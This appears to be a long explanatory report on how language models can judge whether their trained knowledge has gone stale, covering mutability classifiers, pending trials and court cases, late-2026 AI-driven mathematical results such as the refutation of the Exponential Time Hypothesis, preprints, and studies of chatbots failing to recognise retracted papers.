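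The researchers gave 12 language models ten labelled examples each and asked them to classify the 1,270 test questions. They scored the results by weighted F1, which combines what share of the questions of each type a model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.637.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B did best, at 0.875 and 0.874, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than guessing. These models are now old and current ones may do better, but the results show that an ordinary model can often make this judgment when asked.

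Models' uncertainty about their own answers was much less informative. On 400 questions, the researchers compared the labels with two measures of uncertainty, the perplexity of the answer and the average spread of probability over possible next words. Correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. This makes sense, because models' stale claims are as fluent as their current ones.

An earlier study, *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), found more promising differences when it compared the probability six models gave to the first word fragment of their answers. Llama 2 averaged 0.55 on facts with one permanent answer and 0.28 on facts that change. Its chat version averaged 0.88 and 0.79, so post-training had removed most of the difference, though this did not happen in the other two pairs of models. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) looks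 for such signals in models' internal states instead.

Pletenev and colleagues also trained a small classifier, EG-E5, by fine-tuning a multilingual text model on their labels. It scored 0.906, better than all 12 language models. It reads only the question, so it could run before a larger model starts its answer.

The classifier EG-E5 made twice as many errors on evergreen questions as on mutable ones, which would mean more false alarms than missed changes. It wrongly classed the area of Liechtenstein and the winner of a 2024 acting award as changeable. It erred in both directions on superlatives, treating the oldest currency as changeable and the most popular social network as permanent. Questions about people are hard for it because the number of books an author has written can grow while the author is alive but usually not afterwards. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The linguists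 labeled the number of living elephant species evergreen, but in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began listing African forest elephants as a separate species.

The researchers tried the classifier on three tasks:

- **Predicting whether a model's answer is correct.** They added the classifier's output to standard uncertainty measures on six test sets. It contributed to the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons, but the gains were small. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, never rose by more than 0.03 over the best uncertainty measure, and the classifier alone scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A lasting answer is no easier to know in the first place, so this is unsurprising.
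- **Cleaning up test sets.** The classifier found that about 10% of the questions in six popular sets had changeable answers, and 18% in Natural Questions. An outdated official answer can make a correct model look wrong.
- **Explaining when GPT-4o searches the web.** Both the human labels and the classifier's output correlated with its searches at 0.66 or more, while no uncertainty measure exceeded 0.36. GPT-4o's decision to search seems to depend much more on whether an answer can change than on how unsure it is.

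### Finer scales

Two classes are too few to estimate how likely a claim is to have changed, because "mutable" covers both a country's monarch and a share price, which changes far more often. RecencyQA, a dataset by Piryani and colleagues, sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers are likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". Llama 3.3 70B labelled each question 13 times, and the researchers kept the most common label. When they checked 240 questions, the labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76% of them.

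The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. Another language model, Llama, wrote most of the labels, so some of the disagreement may be its error. An error of one class can also matter a lot. If "a few years" means a D of four years and "a year" means a D of one, mistaking the first for the second raises the estimated chance that a claim is stale after 18 months from 31% to 78%.

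Models were also poor at adjusting to circumstances. For each non-stationary question, Piryani and colleagues wrote two background passages with different correct classes, such as one set during the Olympics and one between Games. Gemma was right about 47% of the time with one passage and 45% with the other, but it was right with both for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have been right with both about 21% of the time, so the model tends to choose the same class for both passages.

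Applying one decay rate to all claims seems worse than ignoring their age. Karhade compared ways of ranking facts in a synthetic database and measured how well each put current facts at the top. Ignoring time scored 0.274, while a single decay rate scored 0.015 because it ranked permanent facts low for being old. Separate rates for different kinds of fact scored between 0.241 and 0.260, still no better than ignoring time. *Chronofy* (2026) applied one exponential decay rate to the sources for 897 news questions and used the result to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Its AUROC was 0.479, no better than chance, though all the sources were already relevant and their scores varied little.

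Whether an answer is likely to have changed can depend more on the question's wording than on its subject. The answer to "Who runs the company?" can change, unlike the answer to "Who ran the company in 2016?" In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) trained a small model to classify questions as current, historical or timeless. The 80,145 training questions included nearly identical pairs with different labels. On 36 test questions of this kind, the model got 29 right, compared with 12 for a version trained on labels from simple text patterns. But in a full question-answering system, using the model gave exactly the same accuracy as hand-written rules on all 770 test questions.

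### Treatment by kind of claim

Since simple rules do about as well as trained classifiers in that comparison, and exact durations are hard to predict, a rough sorting is probably enough for most answers. *PACE* (2026), a system that reuses stored answers to customers' questions, already uses such rules to look for words that suggest a price, a promotion or stock levels. It deletes answers about these after an hour by default and keeps stable ones, such as a warranty policy, for longer.

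Software changes more slowly, but a change can affect more than the version number. *Still Fresh?* (2026) describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, kept its agent features in its main code repository in 2024 but had moved them to a separate project by 2025. A model relying on the older text would send a programmer to the wrong repository.

The durations in the table are illustrative round figures, and the chances come from applying the constant-rate formula to a gap of 18 months. If a model knows when a change is scheduled, it should use that schedule instead of these estimates. A claim about a past date, such as who held an office in 2016, counts as settled history.

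| Kind of claim | Assumed mean duration | Chance of change | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Unlimited | None | State it without a flag. Recheck the calculation if in doubt. |
| Settled history | 1,000 years or more | 0.15% or less | State it without a flag. |
| Physical constants | Unlimited at everyday precision | Practically none | State the value without a flag. Mention the edition of the reference values only if the last digits matter. |
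| Records | 3 to 20 years | 7% to 39% | Give the record with its date. Add a flag if people break it often. |
| Officeholders | 4 years | 31% | Compare the end of the term with today's date. Look up the name, or give it with a short flag. |
| Software versions | 6 months | 95% | Look up the current version, or give the last known one with its date. |
| Prices | Days or less | Nearly 100% | Look up the price, or give a rough past figure with its date. |

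## Open questions, pending trials and undecided cases

Text about a pending matter usually mentions that an answer is coming, whereas text about an officeholder or a sports record rarely indicates that the fact will change. An article on a drug trial may give the month when the company expects results, and a report on a lawsuit may give the hearing date. A model that still writes "results are expected in early 2026" at the end of that year has failed to use a date in its training text.

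For a pending matter, the model should estimate how likely it is that an answer now exists and what that answer is likely to be. The change-rate formula is little use here because a pending matter normally changes once, either around an announced date or at an unpredictable time.

### A trial still running at the cutoff

Suppose a trial of a new drug was under way when a model's training data ended. The model's estimate is an 80% chance that the trial has since reported, and about 60% of such trials succeed. The chance of a positive result is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, the chance of a negative one is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance that the trial is still pending is 20%.

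The answer in the training text, that the trial is ongoing, is probably wrong. A positive result is the most likely of the three outcomes, but it is still less than 50% likely. The model can say with reasonable confidence that the trial has probably reported its results and that the model doesn't know them.

The 60% is close to published rates. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) found that 59% of drug programmes that entered phase 3, the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval, ended in approval. The rate was about 36% for cancer drugs and 85% for vaccines, so a model should use the field's own rate if it is available. Approval is only a rough proxy for a positive trial, because one programme may include several trials and a company can drop a drug that works.

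The 80% estimate is harder to justify. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that American law required to post results on a public registry within a year of completion. Only 41% met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all, with a median time of 424 days. Companies often announce the headline result of a large trial in a press release long before then, so the registry understates how much is public. The estimate seems reasonable for a big company's trial that was due to finish a year ago, but too high for a small university trial that finished last spring. Planned completion dates also often slip.

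The two estimates also affect each other, because positive results tend to be published sooner. In a 1998 study of HIV trials, John Ioannidis found a median of 4.3 years from first enrolment to publication for positive trials and 6.5 years for negative ones. If 90% of positive trials have reported by now but only 65% of negative ones, then with the same 60% success rate, there is a 54% chance that a trial has reported a positive result, a 26% chance that it has reported a negative one and a 20% chance that it is still pending. Only 30% of the pending trials would turn out positive (0.06/0.20). So if a user has searched for the results and found nothing, the model should become less optimistic about the drug.

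A 60% success rate for trials of this kind does not entitle the model to report that a particular trial succeeded. Even if the rate were 90%, presenting a guess as a finding would be fabrication, and a patient or doctor could not tell it from a result the model had read about. The model can still mention the success rate if it labels it as such. For example, it can say that about six in ten drugs at this stage go on to approval, which may help someone decide how much hope to place in one of them.

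### A case still before the court

The timing of court decisions can be much more predictable. The US Supreme Court hears arguments from October to April and normally decides every argued case by early July. If a model's training data ends in May and includes a case argued that winter but not yet decided, a model in use that December can treat the case as almost certainly decided. One exception is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a dispute over voting districts, which the Court put off in June 2025 by ordering a second round of argument.

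Whether an appeal is likely to overturn a decision depends on the court. The Supreme Court chooses its cases and often takes one because the justices doubt the lower court's decision. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts about 70% of the Court's rulings since 2007 as reversals. The federal courts of appeals have to hear nearly everything that reaches them, and they reverse fewer than one decision in ten. A typical appeal there takes roughly nine or ten months. A model that knows only that an appeal was pending should therefore guess reversal if the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case, but not if the case was in a court of appeals.

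For the case argued in winter, a 98% chance of a decision and a 70% chance of reversal give a 69% chance that the Court has reversed the lower court. That is well above the 48% for the drug trial, but a model that announced a reversal would still be wrong nearly a third of the time. A reversal also doesn't always decide who wins, because the Court often sends the case back for the lower court to reconsider. The model can safely say that the Court has very probably ruled and that the earlier judgment may no longer stand.

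### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Open questions in mathematics have no set date for resolution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a good example of how disproving a conjecture could affect a model's answers, because many other claims depend on it.

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. There are 2^n settings, so checking them all soon becomes impossible as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to n.

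OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he runs with Bill Gasarch. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × log log n / √(log n). The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any constant c > 0. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, implies ETH, so the result refutes it too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

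A model with a cutoff of May 2026 was trained on none of this. Its answer would probably resemble a text that Gasarch wrote roughly two years earlier and published, after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch writes there that "ETH is widely believed" and adds a personal opinion that the hypothesis is true. Text from shortly before the refutation would have been no better. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, is marked "open" with "high" confidence and has a verification date of 10 August 2026, eleven weeks before the refutation.

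Only part of such an answer is wrong. The table breaks a typical one into its separate claims.

| Claim in an answer with a May 2026 cutoff | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ETH says that 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps for some c above zero | Correct, since this is the definition |
| ETH is unproven but widely believed | Overturned |
| SETH is a stronger and less certain assumption | Correct that it is stronger, but now known to be false |
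| If ETH holds, certain other problems are hard | Correct, since these are theorems |
| Those other problems are therefore hard | No longer supported, and not shown to be false |
| The best algorithm for 3-SAT takes about 1.307^n steps | Overturned in theory, unchanged for any input a computer can hold |

The last row is the most likely to matter to a programmer. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method practical solvers already use. So a model that advised a programmer in December 2026 to use an ordinary solver would have been right, even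 if its reason was out of date.

### Claims that depended on the hypothesis

Researchers cared about ETH mainly because they could use it to argue that other problems were hard, such as finding a group of k people in a social network who all know each other. The obvious method, checking every group of that size, takes about n^k steps for a network of n people. Researchers proved that if ETH holds, no method can do substantially better as k grows. That theorem is as valid as it was in May 2026, but because ETH is false, it no longer gives any reason to think the obvious method is close to the best. A much faster method may or may not exist, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false.

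A model can make this correction only if it has learned that a result depends on an unproven assumption, which popular accounts tend to omit. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, takes about n² steps to compute by the standard method. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no method can be substantially faster unless SETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discusses a complaint by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi that the press had reported this as an unconditional impossibility. A model that learned mostly from such reports would state that nobody can improve on the standard method, without mentioning SETH. If SETH were refuted, that model could learn of the refutation and still repeat the claim about edit distance.

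A model should state the condition whenever a claim has one. "Hard, assuming SETH" remained true after October 2026, and a reader who had heard the news would have seen that the assumption could no longer be relied on. Stating the condition adds two words and casts no doubt on results that researchers have proved.

Some dependent claims do fall along with the claim they depend on. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers long believed that no algorithm could do it in substantially fewer than n² steps. They had also shown that some 15 to 20 other problems were equivalent to it, meaning that a faster method for any one of them would give a faster method for all. In October 2026 Anthropic obtained an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Because the equivalence runs in both directions, the old claim about every one of those problems is now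 false. (The saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n².)

A model can also overgeneralize from a correction. If it finds a search result saying that ETH has been refuted, it might infer that hard problems in general have become easier. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best known algorithm still takes about 2^n steps.

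### Expert opinion as a guide to the answer

Past success rates give some idea of how a drug trial will turn out. For an open conjecture, the nearest equivalent is expert opinion, which in late 2026 was a poor guide to hardness assumptions. Gasarch lists four favourite assumptions, all widely believed. ETH, the 3SUM conjecture and a similar one about shortest paths in a network turned out to be false. Only the unique games conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, turned out to be true.

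Four cases chosen by one person are weak evidence, but there is a reason to expect such a pattern. One fast algorithm is enough to refute a hardness assumption, whereas proving it requires ruling out every fast algorithm. In the 2016 post, Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong results of that kind. Suppose experts are 90% sure a problem is hard. If it is hard, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody proves it within a year, and if it isn't, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a fast algorithm. The chance of a proof that year is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09%, and the chance of a refutation is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If the question is settled that year, there is about an 85% chance that the problem isn't hard, even though the experts' 90% confidence was justified beforehand.

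The imbalance may already be shrinking. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls expecting either a further improvement or a long silence, and says that a proof that the exponent 2.25 was the best possible "never occurred to me". OpenAI produced that proof in late November, about seven weeks after releasing the algorithm, though it covers only methods built from arithmetic operations. A model that has only the older text should therefore be cautious about guessing whether a conjecture was proved or disproved, and should say at most that experts expected it to be true.

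### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. P versus NP, from 1971, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In May 2026 a model would have described both as famous open problems, in much the same words and with the same confidence.

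On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean long and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof checkers. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

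The age of the two problems would have been no help in telling them apart. A standard way to turn a record of failure into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without any. For 2026 the rule gives:

- **Riemann hypothesis:** 1/169, or 0.6%
- **P versus NP:** 1/57, or 1.8%
- **Exponential Time Hypothesis:** 1/29, or 3.4%

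The rule made the Riemann hypothesis the safest of the three to call open. One unlikely event would not discredit the rule, but a second came in the same week, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved the 1979 VP versus VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The rule gives that a 2% chance.

Laplace's rule assumes that next year's attempts will be like those of earlier years, which is no longer true. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October that solved 372 major open problems in a single night. Earlier, it made sense to expect a claim that had stood for decades to stand a little longer. But the time a problem has stayed open reflects how hard people found it, and is little evidence of what AI systems can do.

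People who follow the field closely also underestimated how fast it would move. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) reproduces a conversation from 1 September in which both bloggers agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, for a while. Seven days later, OpenAI announced a solution to one. Gasarch had also suggested on 24 May that an AI solution to a well-known problem might remain a rare event. A model with a May 2026 cutoff would have learned from forecasts like that one and would have needed to discount them.

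Assuming that everything has been solved would be just as wrong. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in the October release, and none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no person or machine will prove P ≠ NP in Fortnow's lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

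A model doesn't have to take a side in that dispute. Only one of the two problems was still open by December, but a model with a May 2026 cutoff could still correctly call both "open as of my training". That wording is also not a troublesome false flag, because it expresses no doubt about anything the model knows. Careful reference works date their claims in much the same way. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) dates its edition and warns that a review date doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the literature since. Only 148 of its 500 entries have separately dated status notes.

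A model needs to mention its training cutoff only when it states whether a question is still open. It doesn't need to do so when explaining what the Riemann hypothesis is, or why a fast solution to one NP-complete problem would give fast solutions to them all.

### Preprints, interim results and early reports

Some findings are provisional when a model learns them, such as those in preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has reviewed them. Brierley and colleagues (2022) compared preprints from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed substantially in 17% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7% of the others. These figures leave out preprints that no journal published, which probably include many of the weakest. But most preprints that reached a journal kept their main conclusion, so a model that refused to rely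 on any preprints would discard a lot of sound information.

Interim results are more likely to mislead about the size of an effect. Researchers sometimes look at the data partway through a trial and stop early if the treatment seems to be working, which is more likely when chance has exaggerated the benefit. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same questions. The relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the completed trials showed a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction, the stopped ones would show about 0.57, a 43% reduction.

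Widely cited early reports have a similar weakness. Ioannidis (2005) followed up 45 such clinical studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found smaller effects in another seven, while 20 held up and 11 had not been seriously tested. A model that knows only the first report of a treatment should therefore usually accept the direction of the result, treat its size as probably too large, and mention that it was an early finding. It is safer to write "A preprint from March 2025 reported a 40% reduction" than "the drug reduces the risk by 40%", because the first statement stays true even if later research contradicts the result.

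The label "preprint" means less in mathematics when a computer has checked the proof. By December 2026, no journal had published the refutation of ETH or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet both are much more reliable than most published medical findings. The formal statement in Lean may still not match the theorem people care about, a general concern that Gasarch raises in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Szeider checked this for OpenAI's refutation of ETH and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

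## Retracted papers

A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The journal publishes a notice, often as a separate short article linked to the original, and marks the original as retracted, but the paper usually stays online. Before it is retracted, the paper has no label marking it as provisional, unlike a preprint or an interim result, and a model learns its finding along with thousands of sound ones.

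Retractions are rare but much more common than they used to be. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 62,735 retracted papers in the October 2026 copy of the Retraction Watch database, which its staff maintain by hand. Of these, 13,210 received their first notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year. About half of the 2023 retractions involved paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers.

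Retraction is often slow. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,330 retracted clinical trials. Half took at least 21 months to be retracted, and a quarter took more than seven years. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions and the trials' authors only 9%.

A retraction does not by itself prove that the paper's claim is false. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, list plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and honest mistakes as the main reasons, and only the last two cast doubt on the finding. Some notices leave open whether the finding is true. In BioMed Research International's notice *Retracted* (2023), on a paper about detecting cancer in CT scans, the publisher reports that somebody manipulated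 the peer review and that it therefore cannot "vouch for the reliability or integrity" of the article. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of errors in assigning participants to diets, but published a reanalysis that reached much the same conclusion. Like the hardness claims that depended on ETH, a retracted finding has lost its support but may still be true.

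### How retracted findings keep spreading

Researchers keep citing retracted papers. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, they received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, which was still about two citations per paper that year.

Few of these later citations mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) mentioned that it had been retracted. Citations acknowledge notorious retractions more often. In an earlier study they summarise, 72% of citations between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism.

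Retracted trials also remain in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials, and recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without them. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of cases and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 of the distorted reviews had reached 157 clinical guideline documents. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

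Wikipedia matters especially because it is a common source of training text. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English edition. Of these, 845 (71.6%) needed correction because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning in the text. By October 2024, about a third of the 845 still had no visible correction. The median time to correction was 3.68 years overall, about five years in the health sciences and under eight months in the physical sciences. Highly cited papers took longer. Human editors tended to correct the text sooner after a program called RetractionBot had added a warning to the reference list.

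A retracted finding appears many times in a model's training data: in the paper itself, in articles that cite it, in reviews and on Wikipedia. Most of those texts present the finding as sound.

### Whether models mention a retraction

In a study published in May 2025, Weikuan Gu and colleagues at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

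In early 2025, Yao, Gu and colleagues tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem-cell papers, asking which study had reached each paper's conclusion (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025). GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in about 46. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and mentioned a retraction 32 times. DeepSeek-V3 never mentioned one, but it had few chances to, because it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three described any of 20 sound comparison papers as retracted.

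In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion, and asked it to assess each article's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 73% of the articles an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team did not ask about retraction outright "because that's not what a user would do".

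The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model gave wholly or partly positive answers about two thirds of the time and called a claim false only 1% of the time. It endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, although the species was based on a single forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about some prominent health topics, such as ivermectin for COVID-19.

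Asking a language model directly whether a paper has been retracted is unreliable. In April 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots on average identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. This difference suggests that the chatbots' answers depended partly on the author's reputation.

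When the researchers repeated the test on seven of the chatbots in July, some answers had changed to phrases such as "worth double-checking". Metze called this kind of hedging useless in practice. It warns users that the information may be out of date but leaves them to check all 132 references themselves, which is the slow task they had wanted help with.

### Retractions from before the cutoff

These failures are surprising because most of the retractions happened before the models' training ended. Of the 217 articles that Thelwall and colleagues used, only eight first attracted serious concerns after GPT-4o mini's cutoff of October 2023.

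In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (April 2026) tested three open-weight models, without web access, on 161 of the most widely discussed retracted articles. All the articles were retracted before October 2023, and the models' stated cutoffs fall at least nine months later. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted.

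| Model | Retracted articles recognised, of 161 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 | 12% |

A model's stated cutoff can be later than the point where its reliable knowledge ends, which Pęzik and colleagues put at about September 2023 for GPT OSS 120B. But that can explain only the latest retractions in a set that goes back to at least 2012. For the most part, news of the retractions was available in time for training and the models failed to connect it with the papers, so neither a correct estimate of the time since training nor a later cutoff would have helped. Retractions differ in this way from a change of prime minister, which a model will normally learn once its training text includes enough reports of it.

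Part of the explanation is probably that passages repeating a retracted finding far outnumber those that mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider collected 48,134 passages citing retracted papers, most of them written before the retraction. Of these, 722 (1.5%) acknowledge the retraction, not counting any written in the year it happened. If a model learns whatever its training text repeats most often, it will learn the retracted finding.

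The form of the notice may also matter. A typical notice gives a paper's title and the reason for its retraction, often without restating what the paper claimed, while the claim circulates in sentences that don't mention the title. A model could learn both that a certain paper was retracted and that green coffee extract reduces obesity (another of the 61 claims) without connecting the two. Labels also vary between publishers, and authors leave unmarked copies on preprint servers and personal pages.

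The models may have learned about more retractions than their answers showed. When they wrongly answered "no", they often explained that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction, which suggests that they searched the abstract without using what they might have learned in training. Thelwall's prompt probably encouraged this by telling them to answer "from its title and abstract", so a different wording might have produced a higher score. All three models were right about the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have coincided on about 0.5, so the models did have some real knowledge of retractions.

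When models correctly said that a paper had been retracted, the details they added were much less reliable. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to "data fabrication", but the journal's notice refers to the origin of the materials, the processing of the data and doubts about the resistance measurements. Another error involved a sound article in the journal *Fractal and Fractional*, for which one model invented an entire retraction notice. The notice named the wrong journal, listed three earlier works that the article had supposedly plagiarised and cited publishing ethics guidelines, and only the article's title was real. Such a notice accuses real people of misconduct, so a model should never supply the text of a notice or the reason for a retraction from memory.

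### What a model's answer is worth

Thelwall also measured how often the models falsely claimed that a paper had been retracted, using 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the models made 28 false claims and 48,803 correct denials, a false-claim rate of 0.057%. On the prominent retracted papers, the three models together were right 73 times out of 483, or 15.1%.

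Suppose, for illustration, that 1 paper in 500 has been retracted, and somebody asks a model about a million papers.

- **Retracted papers:** there are 2,000, and the model recognises 15.1% of them, or about 302.
- **Sound papers:** there are 998,000, and the model wrongly calls 0.057% of them retracted, or about 572.
- **"Retracted" answers:** there are 302 + 572 = 874, of which 302, or 35%, are right.
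- **"Not retracted" answers:** there are about 999,100, and 1,698 of those papers are in fact retracted, or 1 in 588.

A model's answer of "retracted" is wrong about two times in three, but it raises the chance of a retraction from 0.2% to 35%, which is a good reason to look the paper up. An answer of "not retracted" only lowers the chance from 0.2% to 0.17%, so a user learns almost nothing from it.

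The two rates come from different sets of papers, which makes the 35% very approximate. The detection rate is for some of the most discussed retractions, and an obscure retracted paper is probably harder to recognise. If the models recognised only 5% of ordinary retracted papers, an answer of "retracted" would be right about 15% of the time. The assumed share of 1 in 500 may also be too high. Mohasel Arjomandi's data has roughly 27,600 retracted papers among 31 million in biomedicine, or about 1 in 1,100, which would reduce the 35% to 19%.

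The rate of false alarms also depends on who wrote the papers. Half of Boldt's papers in Metze's test were retracted. The chatbots flagged fewer than half of those and wrongly flagged almost 18% of the rest. At those rates, more than a third of the papers they didn't flag were retracted.

### Tools that search

A retraction notice is public and often free to read, so a model that can search should be able to find it, but whether it does depends on which sources it searches. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on Gu's 21 retracted imaging papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, and none noted a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in a repeat test in August it cited five of the papers.

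*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of such tools. Between June and September 2025, the researchers tested nine free services on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They made each request twice.

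| Tool | All five tasks right, of 15 papers | Retracted paper in topic overview without a warning, of 15 | Rating changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

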